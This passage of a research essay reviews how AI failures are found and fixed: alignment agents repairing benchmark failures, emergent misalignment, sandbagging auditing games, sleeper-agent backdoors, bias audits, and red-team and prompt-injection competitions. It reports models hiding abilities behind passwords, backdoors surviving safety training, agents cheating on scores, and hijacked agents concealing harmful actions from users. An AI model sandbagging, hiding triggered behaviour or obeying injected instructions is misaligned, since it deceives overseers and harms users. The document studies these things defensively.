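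For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to devise a method. In the most widely quoted result, on deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. This comparison favors the agents because they could test more than 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. The agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the top human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest either.

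For the question of what holds safety back, how long the agents took to beat the human ideas matters more than whether they beat them. Across the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The average was 8.6 hours for the four failures where some human idea helped without damaging the model. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

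Chen and colleagues chose this task partly because they thought repair was slow. They describe a bottleneck in the human time needed to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix holds up and hasn't broken anything else. If they are right, the claim that noticing is the main obstacle was less true of these failures before 2026 than it is now. Agents that make repair faster also make detection a larger share of the remaining work, unless agents improve at detection just as quickly.

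They also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours on it and used about 2,400 training examples to close 65% of the gap across the ten failures together. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full training, closed 72%.

### Undoing the effects of bad training data

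An earlier experiment at OpenAI had suggested that some repairs need very little data. The experiment studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make quick money.

Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, which produced the same broad misbehavior, and then trained it further on secure code. After 120 secure examples, the rate of misaligned answers on their test questions fell to 0%, according to *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.1%, which comes from a single ambiguous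 answer. A similarly small amount of correct health advice, a field unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of the answers misaligned.

Wang and colleagues conclude only that this particular type of misalignment is easy to reverse. They already knew about the misbehavior, had a set of questions that reliably produced it, and could easily use another model to grade the answers. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehavior did not return fully to their original level.

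They also found a possible way to notice it earlier. One pattern of internal activity, which was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, increased when as little as 5% of the training data was bad examples. The model still gave no misaligned answers on the test at that level, and began to give them only once bad examples made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data. A developer watching that pattern could in principle have caught the problem before any behavioral test did, although the researchers found the pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.

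### One flaw, hunted and removed

So far, the people looking for flaws and the people fixing them have worked on different flaws in different models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried to do both on the same models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which comes much closer to a fair comparison. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for instance to appear safe on a test for dangerous skills.

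A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question, and to imitate a weaker model so that their wrong answers would look natural. The other three were honest, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, because they missed one of the two sandbaggers and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models, and classified two correctly. Random guessing would typically get two or three right.

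Yet the sandbagging was easy to remove. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the investigators still couldn't tell which ones were sandbagging. Detection requires telling sandbagging models from honest ones, but a repair that doesn't harm honest models can be applied to every model.

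Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend, for now, that developers give this training to any model that might be sandbagging, without first checking whether it is. This complicates the claim about noticing, because developers don't have to detect each case if a repair is easy and harmless enough to apply everywhere. They still have to consider that a model might be sandbagging and apply the repair in the right place. Training the models on other tests, where they weren't sandbagging, did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training them not to refuse requests.

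The experiment was small, with one team investigating ten models, including those in a practice round. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-controlled flaw may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model has adopted to pursue its own goal.

### Repairs that only satisfy the test

Some planted flaws have been much harder to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behavior persisted through several standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which provokes a model into misbehaving and then trains it not to. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their trigger, so they hid the behavior more effectively.

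Hubinger and colleagues had hidden the flaw from the start. Wentworth made the stronger claim that training can turn a visible flaw into a hidden one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim better. The researchers started with the kind of misalignment that OpenAI had reversed, which anyone can see by asking a few ordinary questions, and tried three proposed remedies.

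One remedy is to train the model afterward on good examples. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When Dubiński and colleagues asked it to write its answers as Python code, a format that resembled the original bad data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher. It was still only 0.41%, so the training had removed nearly all of the failure. But a developer who ran only the usual test would have had no reason to look for the rest.

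Another remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data, but this left much more misalignment hidden. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test and 22.3% of the time when asked to use the code format. In another dataset, the only bad examples were poisonous recipes for fish. The model trained on it answered normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

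The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behavior look like what the user asked for, in the hope that the model won't adopt it more generally. In one experiment, training without inoculation led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a particular formatting instruction was present. Inoculation almost eliminated this when the model had no other instructions, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the inoculating instruction back. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the behavior, even though this was the opposite of the training instruction.

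This last result fits Wentworth's stronger claim well, since the failure became less visible and, under certain conditions, worse. But the results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction worked far better. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the remedies often reduced misbehavior even when the trigger was present. They say developers should know what a clean test fails to rule out, but they don't recommend abandoning the remedies.

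These findings are compatible with OpenAI's result with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues repaired their model with general conversation, while OpenAI's best repair used good examples of the task the model had learned to do badly. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint that this difference matters, since their model repaired with health advice ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. To choose the better repair, a developer has to diagnose where the misbehavior came from.

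### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant it with short, narrow training, which can leave clear traces in the model's internal activity. In AuditBench, the investigator also had ten guesses at what was wrong with a model that certainly had a flaw. Someone auditing a new product doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and has to decide when to stop looking.

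There are also reasons to think that planted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones. Most accidental faults don't come with training against confession. The red team in the sandbagging game was also actively trying to defeat the investigators. It trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in a chain of thought that someone could have read. Taylor and colleagues think that real sandbagging might be easier to catch for that reason, or harder if the model adapts to the tests.

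Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing detection methods on faults that nobody planted, as Anthropic did when it ran an automated code reviewer over an old Claude Code bug. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used both planted and natural flaws. Their method relies on the idea that a model which already has a behavior somewhere should need less training to display it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, but allow only a small random share of its adjustable parameters to change, typically between 3% and 25%. They then calculate:

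recovered share = (behavior score with limited training) / (behavior score with full training)

A high value suggests that the behavior was already there. The limit on training is essential because almost any model will learn the behavior with full training, and none will with too little.

One of their natural examples was the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to claim it had run code when it hadn't. Their ordinary test questions didn't reveal this, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for invented code runs. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors the automated search had failed to produce.

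An auditor using this method needs to suspect the behavior but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The suspicion can be somewhat vague. For seven of the AuditBench models, training examples on a related topic were enough to tell each flawed model from the original. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, where the list of possible suspicions would be very long.

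### What a benchmark already contains

The repair experiments have a more serious limitation than any question about planted flaws. All ten failures in the study by Chen and colleagues had public benchmarks, so before the 48 hours began, somebody had already noticed each failure, named it, collected examples and worked out how to score them. The experiment supports the claim that repair can be quick once people have a good measure of the failure. It doesn't include the time those earlier steps took, so it can't establish that noticing usually takes longer than repair.

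The results of the two kinds of experiment are also in different units. An investigator's 42% win rate can't be compared directly with the 82% of a gap that a training method closes. The main exception is the sandbagging game, where the contrast between finding and fixing was stark.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research even without trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research depends on judgments with no clear standard, such as how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behavior in other situations. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook, as in Wentworth's argument about human ratings.

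Those errors could carry over into repairs. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents begin to design the measures as well as the methods, a flaw in one measure will affect all later work that tries to improve the score on it. A failure that the measure doesn't capture would remain after every repair, and the rising score would make people more confident that it was gone.

They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 50%, and a reader who saw only the ten reassuring conclusions couldn't tell whether the errors were independent or shared. Agents with the same training are more likely than a varied group of people to make the same mistake.

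Chen and colleagues cite this paper as a reason for their choice of task. Benchmarks measure whether a repair worked, so nobody has to rely on a person's impression. That answers part of the objection, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the failure they care about. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They caught it largely because the agents stated their intentions in their reasoning, which future models may not do.

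Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure is new or rare, because no benchmark exists for it. They propose building a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This would shorten the time between noticing a failure and being able to repair it, but someone would still have to find the first transcripts.

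## Bias audits and what companies did after them

Bias auditors look for unintended flaws in products that people already use. Repeating the test later shows whether the flaw is gone. The best-known example began in 2017 with software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Those products are now outdated, but the auditors tested them twice and recorded when the companies learned of the problem and when they released new versions.

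### A failure found by accident

Joy Buolamwini found the problem as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), while building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. The commercial program that tracked their faces didn't work reliably for people with darker skin, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the installation in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then tried photos of herself in other commercial programs. Several found no face, and when the programs did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

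Photos of one person can't show how often a product fails, and the standard test sets weren't much help either. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, included only 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the auditors divided the set by skin type and gender into four groups, one of which contained about 270 darker-skinned women.

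In April and May 2017, they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The products made these shares of errors:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. Chance can't explain this gap, because in a group of 270 women it would typically shift Microsoft's 20.8% error rate by no more than about five percentage points either way.

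The photos from some African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether this explained the errors. They looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistently good and the members had a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter woman correctly but got 23.8% of the darker women wrong. Skin color itself may still not have been the whole cause, because it may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

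The three companies' documentation gave no results on a standard gender benchmark, so outsiders couldn't tell what the companies had measured. But the results of a conventional test could easily have looked reassuring. If the error rates in the table had held for a set with the same mix of people as IJB-A, the overall error rate would have been about 5% for IBM, 3% for Face++ and 2% for Microsoft. A better test needed only public photographs and someone to label them. In Bajaj's terms, this was incidental blindness, because an available check could have revealed the failure.

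### Seven months to a new version

On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on February 9, 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after being sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on August 21, 2018, and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

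| | In the first audit? | Errors on darker women, May 2017 | Errors on darker women, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three audited companies' systems had overall error rates between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points lower after the repairs, mostly because they made fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

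Microsoft attributed the problem to training data, which it said needed to cover a wider range of skin tones, hairstyles, jewelry and eyewear. It reported that its new version reduced errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. On the auditors' photos, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14.

IBM's repair was much less complete. By the auditors' count, its new version still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six, about half the earlier error rate. IBM's own test, modelled on the audit, put the figure at 3.46% because the company counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

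The 66 days also make IBM look faster than it was. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on the new model for eight or nine months and that it wasn't specifically a response to the paper. So the work must have started around the middle of 2017, about half a year before the auditors contacted IBM. The new model used a different neural network and half a million images with a better balance of people. This was a substantial project, so calling the failure "easy to fix" would be an exaggeration, at least for IBM.

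The auditors caused another delay. They had tested the products by May 2017 but did not send the companies the results until seven months later. Microsoft and Face++ then took a little over six months to release a new version, so notifying them took about as long as the repair. Outsiders who work through an academic paper may add months to the wait for acknowledgement, and a short message in May might have brought the repairs forward by half a year. Nobody outside the companies knows when the fault first appeared or how long it had gone unnoticed.

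### Information or public pressure

The second audit at first looks like an experiment with a control group. The companies that the first audit named improved greatly, while the two it did not name still had error rates for darker women similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

Kairos and Amazon are a weak control group, however. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so their systems may have been even worse then and improved since. The auditors also added Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first study, and Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police. IBM had started work before it received the results, so some of its improvement would probably have happened anyway.

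Even with a perfect control group, the comparison could not show why the named companies acted. They learned from the audit about a failure they might not have measured, but their customers, competitors and critics could also read about it in a newspaper. Either the information or the publicity could have prompted the repair. If the information was enough, the case strongly supports the claim that noticing is the main obstacle. If the companies needed public pressure, they may have already known roughly what the problem was and given it a low priority.

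Kairos's chief executive had written publicly about the first audit, so the company knew that products like its own often failed on darker women. Its software still had a 22.5% error rate on them in August 2018. Knowing about the general problem was evidently not enough for Kairos to fix it within six months, though nobody had given the company figures for its own software, and the auditors had not shared their photos with any company.

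The timing is another sign that publicity may have prompted the companies to act. None of the three named companies released a new version in the 52 days between the private notice and the first newspaper report, and IBM released its new version two weeks after that report. But 52 days may be too short to retrain and release a product.

Public pressure can also lead a company to notice its errors, because a company that expects outsiders to publish its error rates has a reason to measure them first. Results from five companies, none chosen at random, can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of information. To separate them, auditors could test the products of many companies and then randomly divide the companies into three groups. They would send the first group its results privately, publish the second group's results, and tell the third nothing until a second test. If the companies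 that received private reports improved as much as those named in public, they had lacked information, not pressure.

### Repairs that stopped at the audited task

In 2019, Raji and Buolamwini published the second audit, which included results for Amazon, and Amazon later released a new version of its product. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Amazon's and Microsoft's products on different photographs for *Saving Face* (2020). They also tested Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered. They used 20 photos of each of 80 celebrities, who were divided equally among the same four groups.

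| | Gap between best and worst group, gender | Gap between best and worst group, age | Overall accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points | 74.09% |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points | 58.40% |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points | 55.24% |

Microsoft's product misclassified gender in only one of 1,600 photos, which is good evidence that the company had done more than tune its software to the faces of 1,270 politicians. Amazon had one of the worst gaps before an audit named it and one of the smallest afterward. The two measurements used different sets of photos, so they don't give an exact rate of improvement.

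Yet when the same products estimated people's ages, a task no one had publicly audited, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was about 29 percentage points for both companies. Both products were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task and the groups that the auditors tested.

The age results don't prove that explanation, though it is plausible. Nobody had measured the age gap before, so the companies may have already reduced it. Guessing age is also harder. Microsoft's product was wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the auditors accepted any guess within eight years, and that high error rate leaves far more room for a gap between groups. The groups also differed in average age, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, so some of the gap could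 come from age itself.

Tests of other facial analysis tasks have also found bias. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that decide whether two photos show the same person. For that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Knowing that a company has fixed its gender classifier is little help in predicting whether its software will mistake one person for another.

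The companies did more than release new versions, and some of their responses made later audits harder. In September 2019, IBM removed facial recognition from its public service, and Kairos put its own service behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. Raji and colleagues point out that these changes kept some developers from using flawed products, but business customers could still be using them while outsiders had trouble testing them. To try to get more varied training data, IBM also gathered photos from Flickr without asking the people in them.

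In June 2020, after protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. People who objected to any police use of the software may have cared more about these decisions than about any reduction in the error rate.

### When cost stands in for illness

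Anyone with an account and enough photographs could test the face-analysis products, but some failures are visible only to people with access to private records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues investigated one such failure in American health care.

Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm's risk scores to choose patients for programs that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically candidates for the program, and doctors considered those above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

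The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They had each patient's score and the data the algorithm used to calculate it. They also had diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and insurance claims, which showed how ill the patients were and how much their care cost. Outsiders rarely have all of this for a commercial algorithm.

With these records, they could compare the health of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (an average of 4.8 versus 3.8), so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same priority.

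The bias arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Across the whole sample, white patients cost an average of $7,540 a year and had 1.2 active chronic illnesses, while Black patients cost $8,442 and had 1.9. This works out to roughly $6,300 per illness for white patients and $4,400 for Black patients, or about 30% less. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that even equal spending did not mean equal need, because more of the spending on Black patients went toward things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

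Several reasonable checks would have missed the problem. Cost looked like a good substitute for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. Black patients' average score was slightly higher than white patients', at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th, and Black patients made up about 12% of all patients but 18% of those in the program. A hospital that broke down enrolment by race could have concluded that the program was, if anything, generous to Black patients. Comparing results between groups would have exposed the face-analysis failure at once, but finding this problem also required comparing the scores with patients' actual illness.

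Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally ill, the Black share of patients whom the algorithm selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is hypothetical, applies to one hospital, and doesn't measure how many patients later got help.

Their explanation of the bias suggests a straightforward fix, which is to train the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost. The hospital already had the patient diagnoses needed to do this. Choosing the new target still takes judgment, since a simple count of chronic illnesses would treat mild high blood pressure and advanced kidney disease as equal. But this is much less work than rebuilding the algorithm without knowing why it was biased.

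This is one of the strongest cases for the view that noticing comes first. The harm was already present in the data from 2013, six years before the paper came out. The hospital held all the records that revealed it and could in principle have run the same comparison much earlier, but it had no one who asked whether two people with the same score were equally ill.

### When the law requires the audit

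Relying on a curious graduate student or a team with hospital records leaves a lot to luck. New York City tried to make audits routine for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test such software for bias every year, to publish the results, and to tell candidates that they are using it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers who break these rules face fines.

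New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance and problems in handling complaints.

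New York City and the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies. The city found one case of possible non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

These potential violations concern rules about audits and notices, so they don't show that 17 hiring tools were biased. A company could break the law by failing to publish an audit even if its software was fair. It could also comply by publishing an audit with terrible results, because the duties to test, publish and notify are meant to help others notice bias and don't oblige an employer to remove it.

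The law also depends heavily on employers' own disclosures. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't post their audits or disclose that they used AI. Job applicants often didn't know that software was screening them, so they were unlikely to complain. An inspector who starts with the published audits will mostly see employers who tried to comply.

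The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but this is only a first step toward closer scrutiny. The city has a similar weakness in tracking its own use of AI. An August 2026 audit by the Comptroller found that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could reflect better reporting, greater use of the tools, or both.

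### Testing a language model twice

Auditors can test a language model that screens job applications by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's name. They don't need to know who deserved the job, because both copies should get the same answer.

Suppose auditors test a model on 1,000 pairs of applications, with each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The model gives both copies the same decision in 910 pairs, accepts only the first name in 60, and accepts only the second in 30. If names made no difference, the 90 disagreements should divide about evenly, and chance would produce a split this lopsided in only about two of every thousand such tests. The auditors would have good evidence of bias, even though the acceptance rates differed by only three percentage points.

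A second test is harder to interpret. If the split is even a year later, the developer may have repaired the bias, or may have replaced the model for other reasons, in which case the bias could return with the next update. The model might also have detected that the matched applications were a test. To credit a repair to the audit, auditors need a record of which version they tested and the developer's account of what it changed and why. They also need to repeat the test with new applications and, ideally, in jobs that the first audit left out.

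Even a clear finding may have little effect. Audits of AI systems do not often lead to a redesign, a recall or a new rule. The companies in the face-analysis case had famous auditors, national press coverage and results published in the same table as their competitors', so their response is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary audit.

### Failures outside the test

Every audit requires someone to choose the groups, the task and the measure of success. The face-analysis audits used only the labels "male" and "female", because those were the answers the products gave. The audits therefore couldn't show how the software treated people who don't fit either label. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who couldn't start work because a facial analysis system had locked them out of their accounts. They also question whether software should guess gender at all, since even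 a correct guess can reinforce stereotypes, an objection that lower error rates don't address.

An accuracy test can also miss choices that developers made before anyone used the product. Clarifai's celebrity recogniser correctly named 95% of the celebrities in the auditors' photos. But when Raji and colleagues checked the list of people it could name, they found that about three-quarters of those whose ethnicity they could identify were white, compared with 37% on Microsoft's list. They conclude that audits should expose blind spots, and that a good score should not by itself justify using a product.

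The published record is also selective. A large racial gap in a famous product makes a better paper and a better news story than a finding that a product works equally well for everyone. If auditors examine 100 products and find serious bias in 15, and all 15 of those audits are published but only five of the other 85 are, then 75% of published audits will report serious bias, although only 15% of the products examined had it. Published audits can prove that a failure existed, and sometimes that a company fixed it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such failures are.

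New York's hiring law requires employers to publish their bias audits whatever the results, so it could in principle produce a complete record that includes the uneventful audits. But employers with bad results have the strongest reason not to publish, and the Comptroller found that the city had trouble identifying employers that hadn't published.

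## Red teaming and bug bounties

Red teamers and bounty hunters need only one convincing example of a failure, and they can look for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet, whereas an audit measures how often a known kind happens. A developer can pay a few chosen testers and give them special access, usually around the time of a release, or it can offer a reward to anyone who reports a flaw.

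### Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, which had examined over 100 products by October 2024. The team looks for failures and leaves repairs to the people who build each product. The paper therefore covers finding failures in detail but gives no figures for how long repairs took.

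One repair was simple. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, which had a well-known type of security flaw. The developers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network. An automatic check for outdated components could probably have caught the flaw without a red team.

Harmful answers from a language model are harder to diagnose than conventional security flaws. A conventional flaw usually works the same way every time, and an engineer can explain it. When a red teamer gets a harmful answer from a model, the team often can't tell how likely it is to recur, why the model gave it, or which other questions would have the same effect. In one operation, a red team tested an image generator for gender bias using prompts that described scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss. The team sent each prompt 50 times and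 labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Nobody was attacking the system in that example. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user gets harmful content by accident than when an attacker extracts the same content on purpose. But most safety research assumes an attacker. Microsoft's red teamers also posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who was thinking of self-harm.

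Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect red teaming to ever be finished. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of red teaming and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. The team aimed to make attacks harder, since it doesn't believe anyone can rule them out. Finding another example of such a weakness may be much easier than removing its cause.

### Government testers with inside access

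The shortest repair time recorded here is for two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found them when it examined the product in July 2025. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

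The one-day figure comes from OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The figure also leaves out most of the work. CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing after the release. It found the two flaws but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Further analysis then produced an attack that got past those protections and worked about half the time. Since OpenAI released the product in the same month, the flaws were probably open to attackers for a few weeks at most.

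This failure was hard to notice but easy to fix. Finding it took people who understood both conventional computer security and AI agents, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search.

OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute went more slowly. From May to August 2025, the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

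The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its filters. The institute then tested each new version. By the end, it judged the safeguards substantially stronger, because an attack that worked universally now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it. Each repair may have been quick, but the alternating tests and repairs took about three months.

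*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks. Testers could see how the filters scored their attempts, so they knew when they were getting closer. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one attack led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. Anthropic doesn't give repair times.

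Both companies wanted to present their partnership as a success, and these accounts are their own. A company has little reason to publish a post about a problem it left unfixed, so the one-day fix may not be typical.

### A competition open to anyone

An open competition produces far more attempts, from people with much less access. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran one with government institutes and several large developers in late 2025. Participants tried to take over AI agents by prompt injection in 41 simulated situations (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An earlier Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), was larger and also let participants attack agents directly in conversation.

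| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, and each success cost the sponsors less than $5 in prizes. Every model sometimes failed. In the later competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

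In most of the later scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. For example, an agent might carry out a harmful action and then present an ordinary summary of the user's email. Users could inspect the record of what the agent did, but these records are often too long and complicated to check properly, so the people harmed would usually not notice.

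Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants weren't necessarily still discovering new kinds of failure at the end, because they could reuse an approach that had worked. Some approaches worked in 21 of the 41 situations and against models from several companies, so a few underlying weaknesses could account for thousands of successes. To estimate how likely a new kind of failure still was with the Good-Turing method, someone would first have to sort the successes into kinds.

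The success rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed either. Participants could read the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would know much less. But participants also had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of that kind.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and newer models. It had run six times by August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection and other AI developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injection against agent products that people already use, which brings the competition format closer to an ordinary bug bounty.

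### Twitter's cropping algorithm

The best-documented bounty for a failure with no attacker concerned how Twitter, now called X, cropped photos. When a photo was too large for the timeline, an algorithm predicted where people would look first and cropped the photo around that point. On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted an example in which the algorithm had favored his face over a Black colleague's. Many other users ran their own tests over the weekend, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

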